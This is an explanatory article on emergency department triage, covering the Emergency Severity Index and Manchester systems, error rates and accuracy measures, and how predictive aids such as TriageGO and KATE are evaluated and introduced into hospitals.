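# Predictive triage aids in emergency departments: how staff come to accept them, supervise them and supply feedback for retraining

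## How emergency triage works and where it goes wrong

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it because patients often arrive faster than beds and staff become available. A nurse usually assigns each new arrival a triage level, most often from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). A predictive triage aid is software that estimates a patient's risk and recommends a level, but the nurse makes the final decision. The value of such software depends partly on how well nurses triage without it.

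### The first few minutes

The nurse asks what brought the patient in, takes a short history of illnesses and medicines, and looks at skin colour, breathing and alertness. The nurse then measures heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation (how much oxygen the blood is carrying, as a share of the most it can carry). There are no scans yet and usually no blood results. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* followed 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness and found that triage took 2.4 minutes on average and five at most.

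A patient's triage level determines how soon they are seen, and often where. According to ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage*, staff in American emergency departments see the most urgent patients within minutes and often send the least urgent to a separate fast track for quick treatment and discharge. Level 3 patients, who make up 50 to 70% of the total, face long waits. The choice between level 2 and level 3 is therefore probably the most consequential.

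### The Emergency Severity Index, step by step

Two American physicians devised the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a triage scale, in 1998. In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use it, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the guide to the current fifth version. The nurse answers four questions in a fixed order.

The first is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now. Someone who is unresponsive, has stopped breathing or is in severe respiratory distress gets level 1, and the nurse stops the triage assessment there. Lifesaving interventions include assisted ventilation, defibrillation and adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. Tests don't count, so needing an urgent brain scan for a suspected stroke does not by itself make a patient level 1.

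If the answer is no, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, meaning that the patient could easily deteriorate or may have a condition that needs urgent treatment. New confusion and severe pain or distress are also considered at this step. If the answer is yes, the nurse assigns level 2. Typical cases are a stable patient whose chest pain suggests a heart problem, a patient on chemotherapy with a fever, and someone who is actively suicidal. This step requires a lot of judgement. For a pain score of 7 out of 10 or more, the nurse must consider level 2 but doesn't have to assign it. A patient with an injured limb and intact circulation can wait with ice and painkillers even at 10 out of 10, whereas the pain of a sickle cell crisis warrants level 2. The handbook cites research in which nurses' accuracy at this step was about 43%.

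For the remaining patients, the level depends largely on the nurse's prediction of how many types of resource the department will use before it can discharge, admit or transfer them. Laboratory tests count as one type, however many there are. X-rays, intravenous fluids and a specialist's opinion each count as another. Physical examinations, tablets and crutches do not count. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more means level 3. A patient who has lost an inhaler and feels well is level 5. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat who needs a culture is level 4, and a 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen, who will need blood tests, fluids and a scan, is level 3.

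Last, the nurse checks the vital signs of these apparently stable patients. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to consider moving the patient to level 2. The handbook gives the example of a 28-year-old with abdominal pain whose last period was eight weeks ago. She looks like a level 3 patient, but her heart rate of 120 and blood pressure of 92/50 could mean internal bleeding from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, so the nurse moves her to level 2. The nurse still has to use judgment, because a patient with a heart rate of 102 and otherwise normal vital signs can stay at level 3, and some heart medicines prevent the fast pulse that would otherwise be a warning.

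The triage level should describe the patient, not the state of the department. But when beds are short, colleagues sometimes press the triage nurse to downgrade patients, which the Emergency Nurses Association calls "a dangerous but not uncommon practice".

Much of Europe uses the Manchester Triage System instead. About 20 senior emergency doctors and nurses created it in the 1990s for the hospitals of one English city, according to the review *Manchester Triage System*. The nurse picks whichever of 53 flowcharts fits the main complaint, such as chest pain or limb problems, and must rule out the high-priority signs before lowering the level, according to *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization*. The five levels, from most to least urgent, are red, orange, yellow, green and blue. Unlike the ESI, the system does not count expected tests,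 and it sets a maximum wait for each level. At the Italian hospital in *Comparing the National Early Warning Score and the Manchester Triage System*, these waits range from 0 minutes for red to 240 for blue.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the one taken as correct, which is called the reference standard. Over-triage is the opposite error.

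The harm of under-triage is delay, and Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, put numbers on it. They took 5,929 patients at Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California who turned out to have one of three dangerous conditions, and compared those whom nurses had under-triaged with those at the correct level:

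- With aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, under-triaged patients waited 8.9 minutes longer for a scan order and 17.6 minutes longer for an order for heart-slowing medicine. They also spent about an hour longer in the department.
- With subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, the order for blood pressure medicine came 33.3 minutes later. The scan order came only 2.4 minutes later, which may not matter clinically.
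- With a major heart attack of the type called STEMI, there was no meaningful delay.

Nurses in these hospitals follow a protocol for getting a rapid electrocardiogram, so the test that reveals a heart attack did not have to wait until the patient was assigned the right triage level. The study measured times, not deaths, so it does not show how many patients were harmed.

Over-triage mostly hurts other patients. Someone with a minor problem who is assigned level 2 takes a bed or a doctor's attention ahead of someone sicker, and someone assigned level 3 who could have gone to the fast track adds to the crowd in the main department. The evidence for these harms is more indirect. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, think over-triage may contribute to crowding, but they did not measure its effect on patients. They also warn that efforts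 to reduce over-triage may increase under-triage, and vice versa. This problem faces any attempt to improve triage, with or without software.

### How to measure accuracy

Suppose a department sees 1,000 patients, of whom 50 turn out to be critically ill. The counts are invented.

| Nurse's level | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 10 | 760 | 770 |
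| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of critically ill patients who received an urgent level (40 of 50, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of patients without critical illness who did not (760 of 950, also 80%). The 190 patients in the top row who were not critically ill are *false alarms*. They make up 20% of all patients without critical illness but 83% of all patients at level 1 or 2, because critical illness is rare. Either percentage can be called the false alarm rate, so anyone quoting one needs to say which it is.

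The *area under the curve* (AUC) measures how well a scale ranks patients. It is the probability that a randomly chosen critically ill patient has a more urgent level than a randomly chosen other patient, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table above, with only two groups, gives 0.80.

*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match what happens. Of the 230 patients in the top row, 40 were critically ill. If software had put each patient's risk at 10%, it would have predicted about 23, so its estimates would have been too low. The AUC would not show this error, because it depends only on how the estimates rank patients, and halving every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged.

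### How often nurses get it wrong

The largest count of triage errors is in a 2023 study by Sax and colleagues, which covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three nurses wrote rules for judging each triage level by what happened to the patient afterwards. For example, a level 3 patient who then needed a critical drug counted as under-triaged, and one who used fewer than two types of resource counted as over-triaged. By these rules, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%, so about a third of the levels were wrong.

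Many of those errors were small. If only the mistakes the study classes as "meaningful" are counted, under-triage falls to about 1.1% of visits and over-triage to about 7%. But the serious misses included stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs, and patients at level 3 with septic shock who needed a breathing tube. Sensitivity for patients who later needed a critical intervention was 65.9%, and specificity was 83.4%. Under-triage rates differed threefold between hospitals, and Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients after adjustment for other characteristics.

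These rates rely on hindsight, because the rules treat the patient's later needs as if the nurse could have known them on arrival. There is also dispute about how to define the correct level. The rates are for version 4 of the ESI, which the Emergency Nurses Association has since revised.

The scale performs somewhat better against other reference standards. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients and judged the scale by deaths soon after arrival and admissions to intensive care. Sensitivity was about 82% on either measure, so roughly one critically ill patient in five did not get an urgent level. Specificity was 70.5% for deaths and 81.7% for intensive care. Part of the gap from the Kaiser figure must come from the definitions, because the Kaiser rules also count treatments such as concentrated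 sugar solution for low blood sugar, which many patients receive without being admitted to intensive care. Sensitivity for deaths ranged from 46% to 100% across the individual studies, so the pooled figure is a poor guide to any single hospital.

Average accuracy figures for triage hide differences between age groups. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, analysed 418,025 visits to a Boston hospital, counting a death in hospital or an intensive care admission within 24 hours as the critical outcome. The AUC was 0.818 for patients aged 18 to 64 and 0.754 for those aged 80 and over, and specificity fell from 69.0% to 48.8%. Sensitivity was slightly higher in the older group, at 88.9% against 86.0%. However, older patients at level 3 were about three and a half times as likely to have the critical outcome as younger patients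 at the same level, which is effectively a calibration problem.

Triage errs further towards caution with children. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* applied similar rules at 21 Kaiser departments. Nurses over-triaged 58.5% of more than a million visits and under-triaged 7.4%, according to MDedge's *How common pediatric emergency mistriage*. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* reports over-triage in 57.1% and under-triage in 8.5% of 74,564 children's visits for behavioural health.

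The Manchester system does not look obviously better or worse than the ESI. *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System* (Gräff, Berger and colleagues, 2026) followed 355,135 patients at a German university hospital from 2014 to 2023. The AUC for intensive care admission stayed between 0.831 and 0.862, close to the 0.88 that Wandl and colleagues found for the ESI, but the patients and hospitals differ too much to rank the two systems. Gräff and colleagues reasonably call the accuracy stable, although the lowest values came in the last two years.

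### Whether two nurses would agree

Researchers cannot answer this from routine records, because normally only one nurse triages each patient. They have to use written cases or bring in a second assessor, and they often report the result as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance agreement. Its formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

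The correction can be large. If the columns of the table above were a second nurse's verdicts, urgent and not urgent, the two nurses would agree on 800 of 1,000 patients. But because both call most patients non-urgent, they would agree on about 743 by chance alone, and kappa would be only 0.22.

Nurses can agree with one another and still triage poorly. *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (Ivanov, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier test in a classroom-like setting in which nurses agreed well but chose the correct level only 59.6% of the time. In the paper's own study, three clinicians reviewed a random sample of real triage records and settled on a correct level for 729 of them. The nurses' original levels matched in 59.8% of these cases, and in only 41.4% of those on the boundary between levels 2 and 3. Mednition, which ran the study, also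 built the triage software tested in the paper and so had an interest in a low score for nurses. The result is still hard to dismiss, because each reviewer alone matched the panel's final answer only about 75% of the time, despite working away from a busy waiting room and having helped decide that answer.

Nurses and doctors also disagree. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, a nurse and a physician gave the same triage level to 799 of 1,505 children, or 53%, which works out to a kappa of about 0.35. All but 27 of the disagreements were by a single level.

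A predictive aid is meant to give every nurse the same estimate of risk from the same arrival data, based on the records of past patients. This should help nurses identify more of the seriously ill people who would otherwise wait at level 3. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage*, reviewed eight studies and found better identification of critically ill patients and some promise of lighter workloads, though most of the studies were retrospective and involved nurses very little.

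## How the aid turns arrival data into a recommendation

TriageGO, a predictive triage aid, grew out of research at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. Its developers first called it HopScore and then built it into the hospital's electronic record as E-triage, according to *HopScore*, a project summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that two Johns Hopkins hospitals were using it. It is now a commercial product. Two of its developers, Jeremiah Hinson and Scott Levin, disclosed in ACEP Now that they are entitled to royalties.

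TriageGO's developers mainly wanted to fix triage level 3, which can group patients with very different risks. For example, a 20-year-old and an elderly patient who both have chest pain can end up there, and in a crowded department they would wait with the same priority. ACEP Now uses this example to argue that the 20-year-old belongs in the fast track. TriageGO is designed to separate such patients by estimating each one's risk from the records of earlier patients.

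### From arrival data to three probabilities

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes the current design. The aid uses information that the nurse or the record already has: age, sex, how the patient arrived, the chief complaint, active medical problems and five vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and systolic blood pressure). None of these inputs describes how the patient looks, so grey skin or a frightened expression can affect the recommendation only if the same illness also shows up in a vital sign or the complaint. This is a good reason to leave the decision with the nurse.

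From these inputs the software estimates the probability of three outcomes:

- critical care, meaning admission to intensive care or death in hospital
- emergency surgery, meaning any operation in an operating room within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next
- admission to hospital.

The models learn from past visits, each of which pairs the arrival data with a *label*, the correct answer for the model to predict, which here is what happened to the patient. The first published version was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions (is the heart rate above 110? is the patient over 65?) to match a patient with a small group of similar past patients. The tree's estimate is the share of that group who had the predicted outcome, and the forest averages the estimates of all its trees.

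Each hospital gets its own models. According to Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*, setting up the tool begins with a thorough analysis of historical data. Hospitals differ in whom they admit, so a model trained at one could be systematically wrong at another. But a small hospital has little data on critically ill patients to train its models.

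Outcome labels can also miss patients who need urgent treatment but recover quickly. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline at once and is level 1 on the ESI. If the drug works and the patient goes home that evening, the record shows no intensive care, surgery or admission, so the model is trained as if the patient had never been in danger.

### From probabilities to a level

The software compares the patient's probabilities of critical care and emergency surgery with fixed thresholds. If either is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. Levin and colleagues describe this rule without giving the thresholds, so the example below uses invented ones, along with an invented patient.

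A 68-year-old man walks in with abdominal pain that began this morning. His heart rate is 104, his breathing rate 20, his oxygen saturation 95%, his temperature 37.9°C and his systolic blood pressure 108. His record lists diabetes and an irregular heartbeat. He will need blood tests and a scan, which makes him level 3 on the ESI. But a heart rate above 100 is a reason to consider level 2, so a nurse could reasonably choose either level.

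1. The models estimate a 3% chance of critical care, a 7% chance of emergency surgery and a 52% chance of admission.
2. Suppose a chance of 20% or more for either of the first two outcomes means level 1, and 5% or more means level 2. The man's 7% chance of surgery puts him at level 2.
3. If both chances had been below 5%, the software would have used the third. Suppose 30% or more means level 3, 10 to 30% means level 4, and anything lower means level 5. He would then have been level 3.
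4. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and the reasons for it, and either accepts it or assigns another.

The reasons come from Shapley values, a method of dividing a prediction among its inputs. If the average patient has a 1% chance of emergency surgery, the method divides the other six percentage points of this man's predicted risk among his details. It might attribute three to the complaint, one and a half to the heart rate, one to his age and half a point to his temperature. The software then turns the values into plain language. These reasons explain how the model calculated the risk, not what is causing the man's illness, and they may or may not help the nurse.

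### What moving a threshold does

The man in the example is close to the threshold. If it were 8% instead of 5%, the same estimate would put him at level 3. The table shows this effect across 10,000 invented visits, 200 of which end in critical care or emergency surgery. For simplicity, it uses one combined risk.

| Threshold for level 2 or higher | Patients flagged | Critical cases caught | Critical cases missed | False alarms |
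|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 110 | 90 | 490 |
| 5% | 1,200 | 152 | 48 | 1,048 |
| 2% | 2,200 | 182 | 18 | 2,018 |

Every row uses the same model with the same AUC, but as the threshold falls, sensitivity rises from 55% to 91% and specificity drops from 95% to 79%. The number of false alarms per additional critical case caught also grows. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% adds about 13 false alarms for each additional case, and lowering it from 5% to 2% adds about 32.

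Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many false alarms one catch is worth. If the estimates are well calibrated, patients right at a 5% threshold include one true case for every 19 false alarms. A hospital that chooses 5% is implicitly saying that missing a critical case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. In general, for a threshold *t*:

*t* ÷ (1 − *t*) = harm of a false alarm ÷ harm of a missed case

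At a threshold of 2%, the ratio of the harm of a false alarm to the harm of a missed case is 1 to 49. The formula treats the harm of a false alarm as constant, which is probably wrong in a crowded department, because each extra patient at level 2 makes the others wait longer. A threshold that works on a quiet morning may therefore be too low on a busy Monday night.

The admission thresholds determine who goes to the fast track. Levin and colleagues report that the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4% in live use at three American departments.

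Thresholds can also make a comparison with nurses unfair, because an aid that flags more patients will almost always catch more of the sick ones. TriageGO's developers avoided this when they tested an early version on 172,726 past visits. They set the thresholds so that the software assigned as many patients to each level as the nurses had. It moved 14,326 patients from the nurses' level 3 to a more urgent level, and 6.2% of these had needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7% at level 3.

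### KATE: learning from triage levels

KATE, made by Mednition, learns from a different label, the triage level itself. It also runs at a different point, after the nurse has chosen a level, and alerts her if that level looks wrong.

Much of what a triage nurse knows about a patient is in the written notes, so KATE first converts these into data. The software splits the text into phrases and matches them against a large dictionary of medical terms. "Chest pain", "denies chest pain" and "history of myocardial infarction" become three separate features. KATE combines these with vital signs, pain scores and features based on the ESI handbook, such as the presence of a high-risk complaint. The final model uses 7,679 features and is built with XGBoost, a method that adds decision trees one at a time, each fitted mainly to the cases that the earlier trees got most wrong.

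Nurses' triage levels are often wrong, and a model trained with them as labels will learn the mistakes. Ivanov and colleagues had 147,052 usable visits from two American hospitals, too many to check by hand, so they looked for records where a preliminary model disagreed with the nurse. Clinicians reviewed 19,652 of these records and changed the level in 59%. Training on the corrected records improved accuracy on the test set by about 7% overall and by 17% for level 2.

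On the test set, the panel-reviewed sample of 729 records, KATE scored 75.9% and the nurses 59.8%. On the boundary between levels 2 and 3, KATE scored 80% and the nurses 41.4%. KATE over-triaged 6.9% of level 3 patients, compared with 7.9% for the nurses, so its higher scores did not come from moving every patient up a level.

This is a large gap, but it probably overstates KATE's advantage. The study team that corrected the training records also set the answers for the test, so KATE, unlike the nurses at the two hospitals, could learn how that team judged borderline cases. The team also dropped 71 of the original 800 records because the documentation was too thin or the reviewers couldn't agree, and a nurse at the bedside has the most to add in cases like these. The test measured agreement with a panel rather than how well KATE predicts who becomes critically ill. The study also left the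 effect of real-time alerts on nurses to later research.

### Language models

Language models are trained on large amounts of text and can process a triage note or a whole conversation without a dictionary of terms. Two 2026 studies tested them on real patients' records, one much more rigorously than the other.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, 2026) compares three models on recorded conversations between nurses and patients at Lille University Hospital in France. The simplest, TRIAGEMASTER, reduces the transcript to 100 numbers and feeds them to a small neural network along with the vital signs. URGENTIAPARSE passes the transcript through FlauBERT, a small French language model, then uses XGBoost to choose a level. EMERGINET represents patients and triage levels as points in the same mathematical space and picks the level nearest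 the patient. Three senior emergency physicians set the correct level on France's six-level scale, using only what was known at triage.

URGENTIAPARSE agreed with the physicians in 90.0% of cases and the nurses in 30.3%, but neither figure is a believable guide to new patients. The model was right about all 526 patients it had trained on but only about half of the 131 held back for validation. This is severe overfitting, which means memorising the examples instead of learning the pattern. Together, those results give 90.0% overall, exactly the headline figure. Lansiaux describes the results as validation performance, but those for the two most urgent levels cover 90 patients, which is every such patient in the sample. The headline figure therefore seems to include the training patients.

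An accuracy of 50% is also slightly worse than assigning every patient to the most common level, which would have been right for 54% of this sample. TRIAGEMASTER had the best accuracy on patients held back for testing, at about 72%, which reverses the published ranking.

The nurses' score is also questionable, because it implies that half of their levels were wrong by more than one step, but elsewhere the study reports only 47 such cases among 657 patients. Those 657 were less than 1% of the 73,236 visits in the period, because fewer than ten nurses volunteered to record their interviews. Only four patients were at the most urgent level. Lansiaux acknowledges the overfitting and the narrow sample, and does not recommend using the model on patients yet.

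The second study is much stronger. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested a system called MECR-RAG on 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital. They did no extra training of the underlying language model, DeepSeek-V3. Instead, the system looks up relevant material for each patient and adds it to the model's instructions, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. It works in five steps:

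1. The model summarises the nurse's note.
2. It picks up to two relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines, favouring dangerous conditions and abnormal vital signs.
3. It predicts which specialty will treat the patient.
4. The system searches 3,000 past visits for similar patients of the same age group and specialty.
5. The model derives one provisional level from its own assessment of risk, one from the guidelines and one from the past cases. It then settles on a final level, with an explanation and a rating of its confidence.

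Two senior nurses, unaware of the original levels, set the reference standard, and a third resolved disagreements. MECR-RAG matched this standard in 80.2% of cases. The same language model without retrieval matched it in only 54.2%, mostly because it over-triaged. When Wong and Wong grouped the five levels into immediate, urgent and non-urgent, retrieval cut over-triage from 28.8% to 12.7%. The guidelines helped most with the most critical patients, and the past cases helped most with levels 3 and 4, where written rules leave more to judgement.

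The number of under-triaged patients barely changed with retrieval, from four to three, but the kind of error changed. Without retrieval, the model placed four urgent patients in the non-urgent group. With retrieval, it made no such errors, but it placed three of the 46 patients who needed immediate care in the urgent group. These numbers are too small to show that retrieval makes the system less safe, but a total count of under-triage would miss the change in the kind of error.

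Wong and Wong also checked the levels against what happened to 226 of the patients, all at a single hospital. Of the 130 who needed substantial treatment or admission, MECR-RAG put 124 in the top three levels and the nurses on duty put 117 there. Of the other 96, the system correctly put 77 in the bottom two levels and the nurses 78. Only 13 patients had a life-threatening course, and both the system and the nurses gave all of them an immediate level, so the difference was in moderately ill patients.

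MECR-RAG takes about a minute per patient, which would be slow for a nurse waiting at a screen. Wong and Wong propose running it in the background and alerting a senior nurse only when its recommendation differs from the assigned level in a way that could be unsafe. The language models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so retrieval may well help newer ones less.

### Why good discrimination does not establish benefit

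Most studies of triage aids report discrimination, which is how well the model ranks patients and is usually measured by the AUC. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage and found only four similar enough to pool. These date from 2018 to 2021 and predicted critical care or deterioration in adults, with a pooled AUC of 0.874. The studies varied so much that a new hospital could expect an AUC anywhere from about 0.80 to 0.92.

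Each of the four models had a higher AUC than conventional triage in its own study, by 0.065 to 0.120. But the models' pooled AUC alone cannot show that software is better than nurses. The ESI's pooled AUC for intensive care admission is slightly higher, at 0.88, though the patients and definitions differ. Only comparisons on the same patients are informative, and Ashour and colleagues could not pool those because the studies did not report the necessary statistics.

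The review also projects what an aid might do over 10,000 visits: 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases and 45 to 120 more false escalations. The calculation is simple:

- missed cases = (1 − sensitivity) × visits × share critically ill
- false escalations = (1 − specificity) × visits × share not critically ill

If 5% of patients are critically ill, sensitivity has to rise by only 2.4 percentage points for 12 fewer of them to be missed. The 45 extra escalations mean that specificity falls by about half a point. Three or four false escalations for each additional patient found would be a good trade, but these figures are projected rather than observed. They depend on assumed rates of critical illness and on the thresholds in the original studies, some of which predicted sepsis or hospital admission rather than critical illness. Ashour and colleagues call the projections illustrative, and the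 figures should carry little weight in a decision to buy an aid.

A model with a high AUC can still fail to benefit patients for several reasons. The first is poor calibration, which the AUC does not detect. If a model's estimates were all half what they should be, the man with abdominal pain would be given a 3.5% chance of surgery instead of 7%, and he would drop to level 3. Ashour and colleagues assessed 14 prediction-model studies for bias and rated only one as low risk. Poor reporting of calibration and a lack of testing at other hospitals were common weaknesses.

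An aid can also be accurate without improving triage. If it identifies 80% of critically ill patients but the nurse had already identified the same people, it adds only false alarms. Its benefit depends on how often it is right when the nurse is wrong, and whether she then changes her mind.

Correcting a patient's triage level helps only if treatment starts sooner as a result. At Kaiser Permanente, patients with major heart attacks already got a rapid electrocardiogram whatever their level, so an aid that moved all of them to level 2 would probably have done little for them, even though it would have improved the triage statistics.

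Finally, an aid often performs worse in a working department than it did on old records. Wong and Wong cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely known warning tool that did materially worse in independent evaluations after hospitals had begun to use it. Missing data, a different mix of patients and poorly timed alerts can each reduce performance, and a retrospective study won't show how much they matter at a particular hospital.

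## Introducing the aid to a working department

A careful hospital introduces an aid in stages and is prepared to stop at any of them. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, noted that the field had no agreed names for these stages, but the order is usually something like this:

| Stage | What it tests | What would stop the process |
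|---|---|---|
| Validation on local records | Accuracy and calibration on the hospital's own past patients | No gain over the nurses' levels, or poor results for one group of patients |
| Silent running | Accuracy, missing data and delay on live patients, while staff cannot see the output | A sharp fall in accuracy, or recommendations that arrive too late |
| Small supervised pilot | How a few nurses respond | Harm to a patient, slower triage, or alerts that nurses ignore |
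| Staggered go-live | Whether the results hold in other departments | Worse results than in the departments before |
| Routine use | Whether the results last | A serious fault or a steady loss of accuracy |

The hospital should set the exact limits in advance, because after a year of preparation few people will want to hear that the aid isn't good enough. According to *Accelerating health system innovation*, clinical experts at Duke's health innovation institute help choose the outcome measures, and the team sets targets against standard practice, before anyone builds a model.

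### Validation on local records

The hospital first runs the aid on its own past visits and compares the results with the levels its nurses chose. Inspira Health assessed its nurses' triage before adopting KATE and found under-triage in 23.2% of all visits and 51.1% of high-risk presentations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign inside Inspira Health's emergency department transformation*. The overall rate is seven times the 3.3% at Kaiser Permanente. The nurses' performance is unlikely to differ that much, so the two organisations probably used different reference standards. To compare triage before and after introducing the aid, a hospital has to use the same standard for both.

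A test of the aid should use only what the nurse knew at triage. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-processing research, found that tests of triage models typically use notes containing information from later in the visit. This inflates accuracy because later information, such as a scan result, can give away part of what the model is supposed to predict.

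Duke's team also estimates workload at this stage, including the number of alerts per shift and the time each takes to evaluate. A tool that differed from nurses on 15% of 200 daily arrivals would produce 30 alerts a day. Where possible, the team repeats the test on more recent patients and at its community hospitals.

### Silent running

In silent running, the aid processes live patient data and the hospital stores its recommendations without showing them to the staff treating those patients, so care goes on as usual.

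*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from outside triage. It describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model had an AUC of 0.90 on images held back from the original set. When the team ran it silently on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged every kidney, so it caught all 136 obstructed ones and raised false alarms for the other 387.

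The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. After retraining on both sets, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

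The old images were all in the right format, so they could not have revealed this fault. A triage aid might develop a similar fault if a thermometer records Fahrenheit or the list of chief complaints changes. Running the aid silently also shows how often a vital sign is still missing when the aid needs it.

A silent run can also reveal that the mix of patients differs from the one in earlier tests. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports a silent run of a model that predicted deterioration within 96 hours from chest X-rays. Each prediction took about two seconds, so delay was not a problem. But only 10.1% of the 375 X-rays came from patients who deteriorated, compared with 20.3% in the test on old records. If sensitivity and specificity were both 80%, that change alone would lower the share of flagged patients who deteriorate from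 about 50% to 31%.

How long to run silently depends on how rare the outcome is. Suppose a department has 150 arrivals a day and 1% are critically ill, which makes 45 such patients in 30 days. If the aid flags 80% of them, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.12

The true sensitivity could therefore be from about 68% to 92%. After 180 days, the margin of error shrinks to about 5 percentage points. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run of a model for predicting length of stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, covering 1,052 admissions. The team calculated the results monthly, which makes a gradual decline easier to spot.

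*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) adds two checks before the next stage: comparing results across patient groups and running a documented stress test with unusual inputs. For a triage aid, the stress test could include blank fields, impossible vital signs and a patient with two serious complaints.

Silent running cannot show how staff will respond to predictions, because they don't see them. The same limit applies to any side-by-side comparison of predictions. At seven Mount Sinai hospitals, researchers compared a model's predictions of admission with the assessments of more than 500 nurses over nearly 50,000 visits. Combining the two did not significantly improve accuracy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. That result does not show whether nurses who saw a prediction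 would act on it, or what they would do if they had good reason to disagree.

Accuracy tests also measure only part of triage, which involves more than assigning a number. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, a 2026 study based on observation and interviews in three Danish departments, describes triage as a dynamic process shaped by uncertainty and by how the department is organised.

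### The supervised pilot and DECIDE-AI

In the pilot, a few nurses see the recommendations and can act on them, so the aid can affect patients for the first time. A senior nurse or doctor should be available to review disagreements while people still remember the patient. The pilot can show whether triage slows down, which alerts nurses ignore and how often a recommendation changes someone's mind, but it is usually too small to show whether patients do better.

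Some staff worries are easy to test when a department introduces an aid. At Shady Grove Medical Center, nurses feared that KATE would slow them down by adding another step. The hospital's chief operating officer says in a Business Wire press release that the tool has since won them over, but timing triage before and during the pilot would be better evidence. First impressions may also be misleading. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, a survey of nurses at nine pilot departments in Shanghai, included only those who had used their system for at least three months.

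DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting the early live evaluation of AI decision aids. Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries, who rated and debated possible items over two rounds. A smaller group then voted on the items, and each needed 80% support to be included. The checklist has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that would suit most clinical studies.

Researchers who follow it state who the aid is for, which version they used, what training the users received and how the output appeared on screen. They report how often users agreed with the aid and why they departed from it. They also list software errors and any harm, including indirect harm, such as a patient waiting longer because the aid moved someone else ahead.

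The experts disagreed about changing the software during a study. A change can make the results of a large trial impossible to interpret. But a hospital running a pilot may well want to reword an explanation or move a threshold after the first week, and Vasey and colleagues see value in such changes if the team makes them safely and reports them all.

The DECIDE-AI checklist omits trust and interpretability because the experts knew of no accepted way to measure either, though both are among the things a hospital would most like to learn about from a pilot. DECIDE-AI is also a guide to reporting a pilot, not to running one well, so a team that never studied how users' performance changed with experience can comply by saying so and giving a reason. A completed checklist therefore makes a pilot easier to judge but doesn't show that it was well run.

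### What staff need to learn

Staff should know the aid's intended use before they see its first recommendation. The aid does not diagnose, and a level 5 recommendation is no reason to skip the assessment.

Staff also need to know where the aid is weak, preferably through examples. TriageGO, for instance, has no direct information about how a patient looks, and its outcome labels can make a severe allergic reaction look harmless. A nurse who knows this will give such a patient adrenaline and assign level 1 whatever the aid recommends, while one who has only heard that the aid is "highly accurate" may hesitate.

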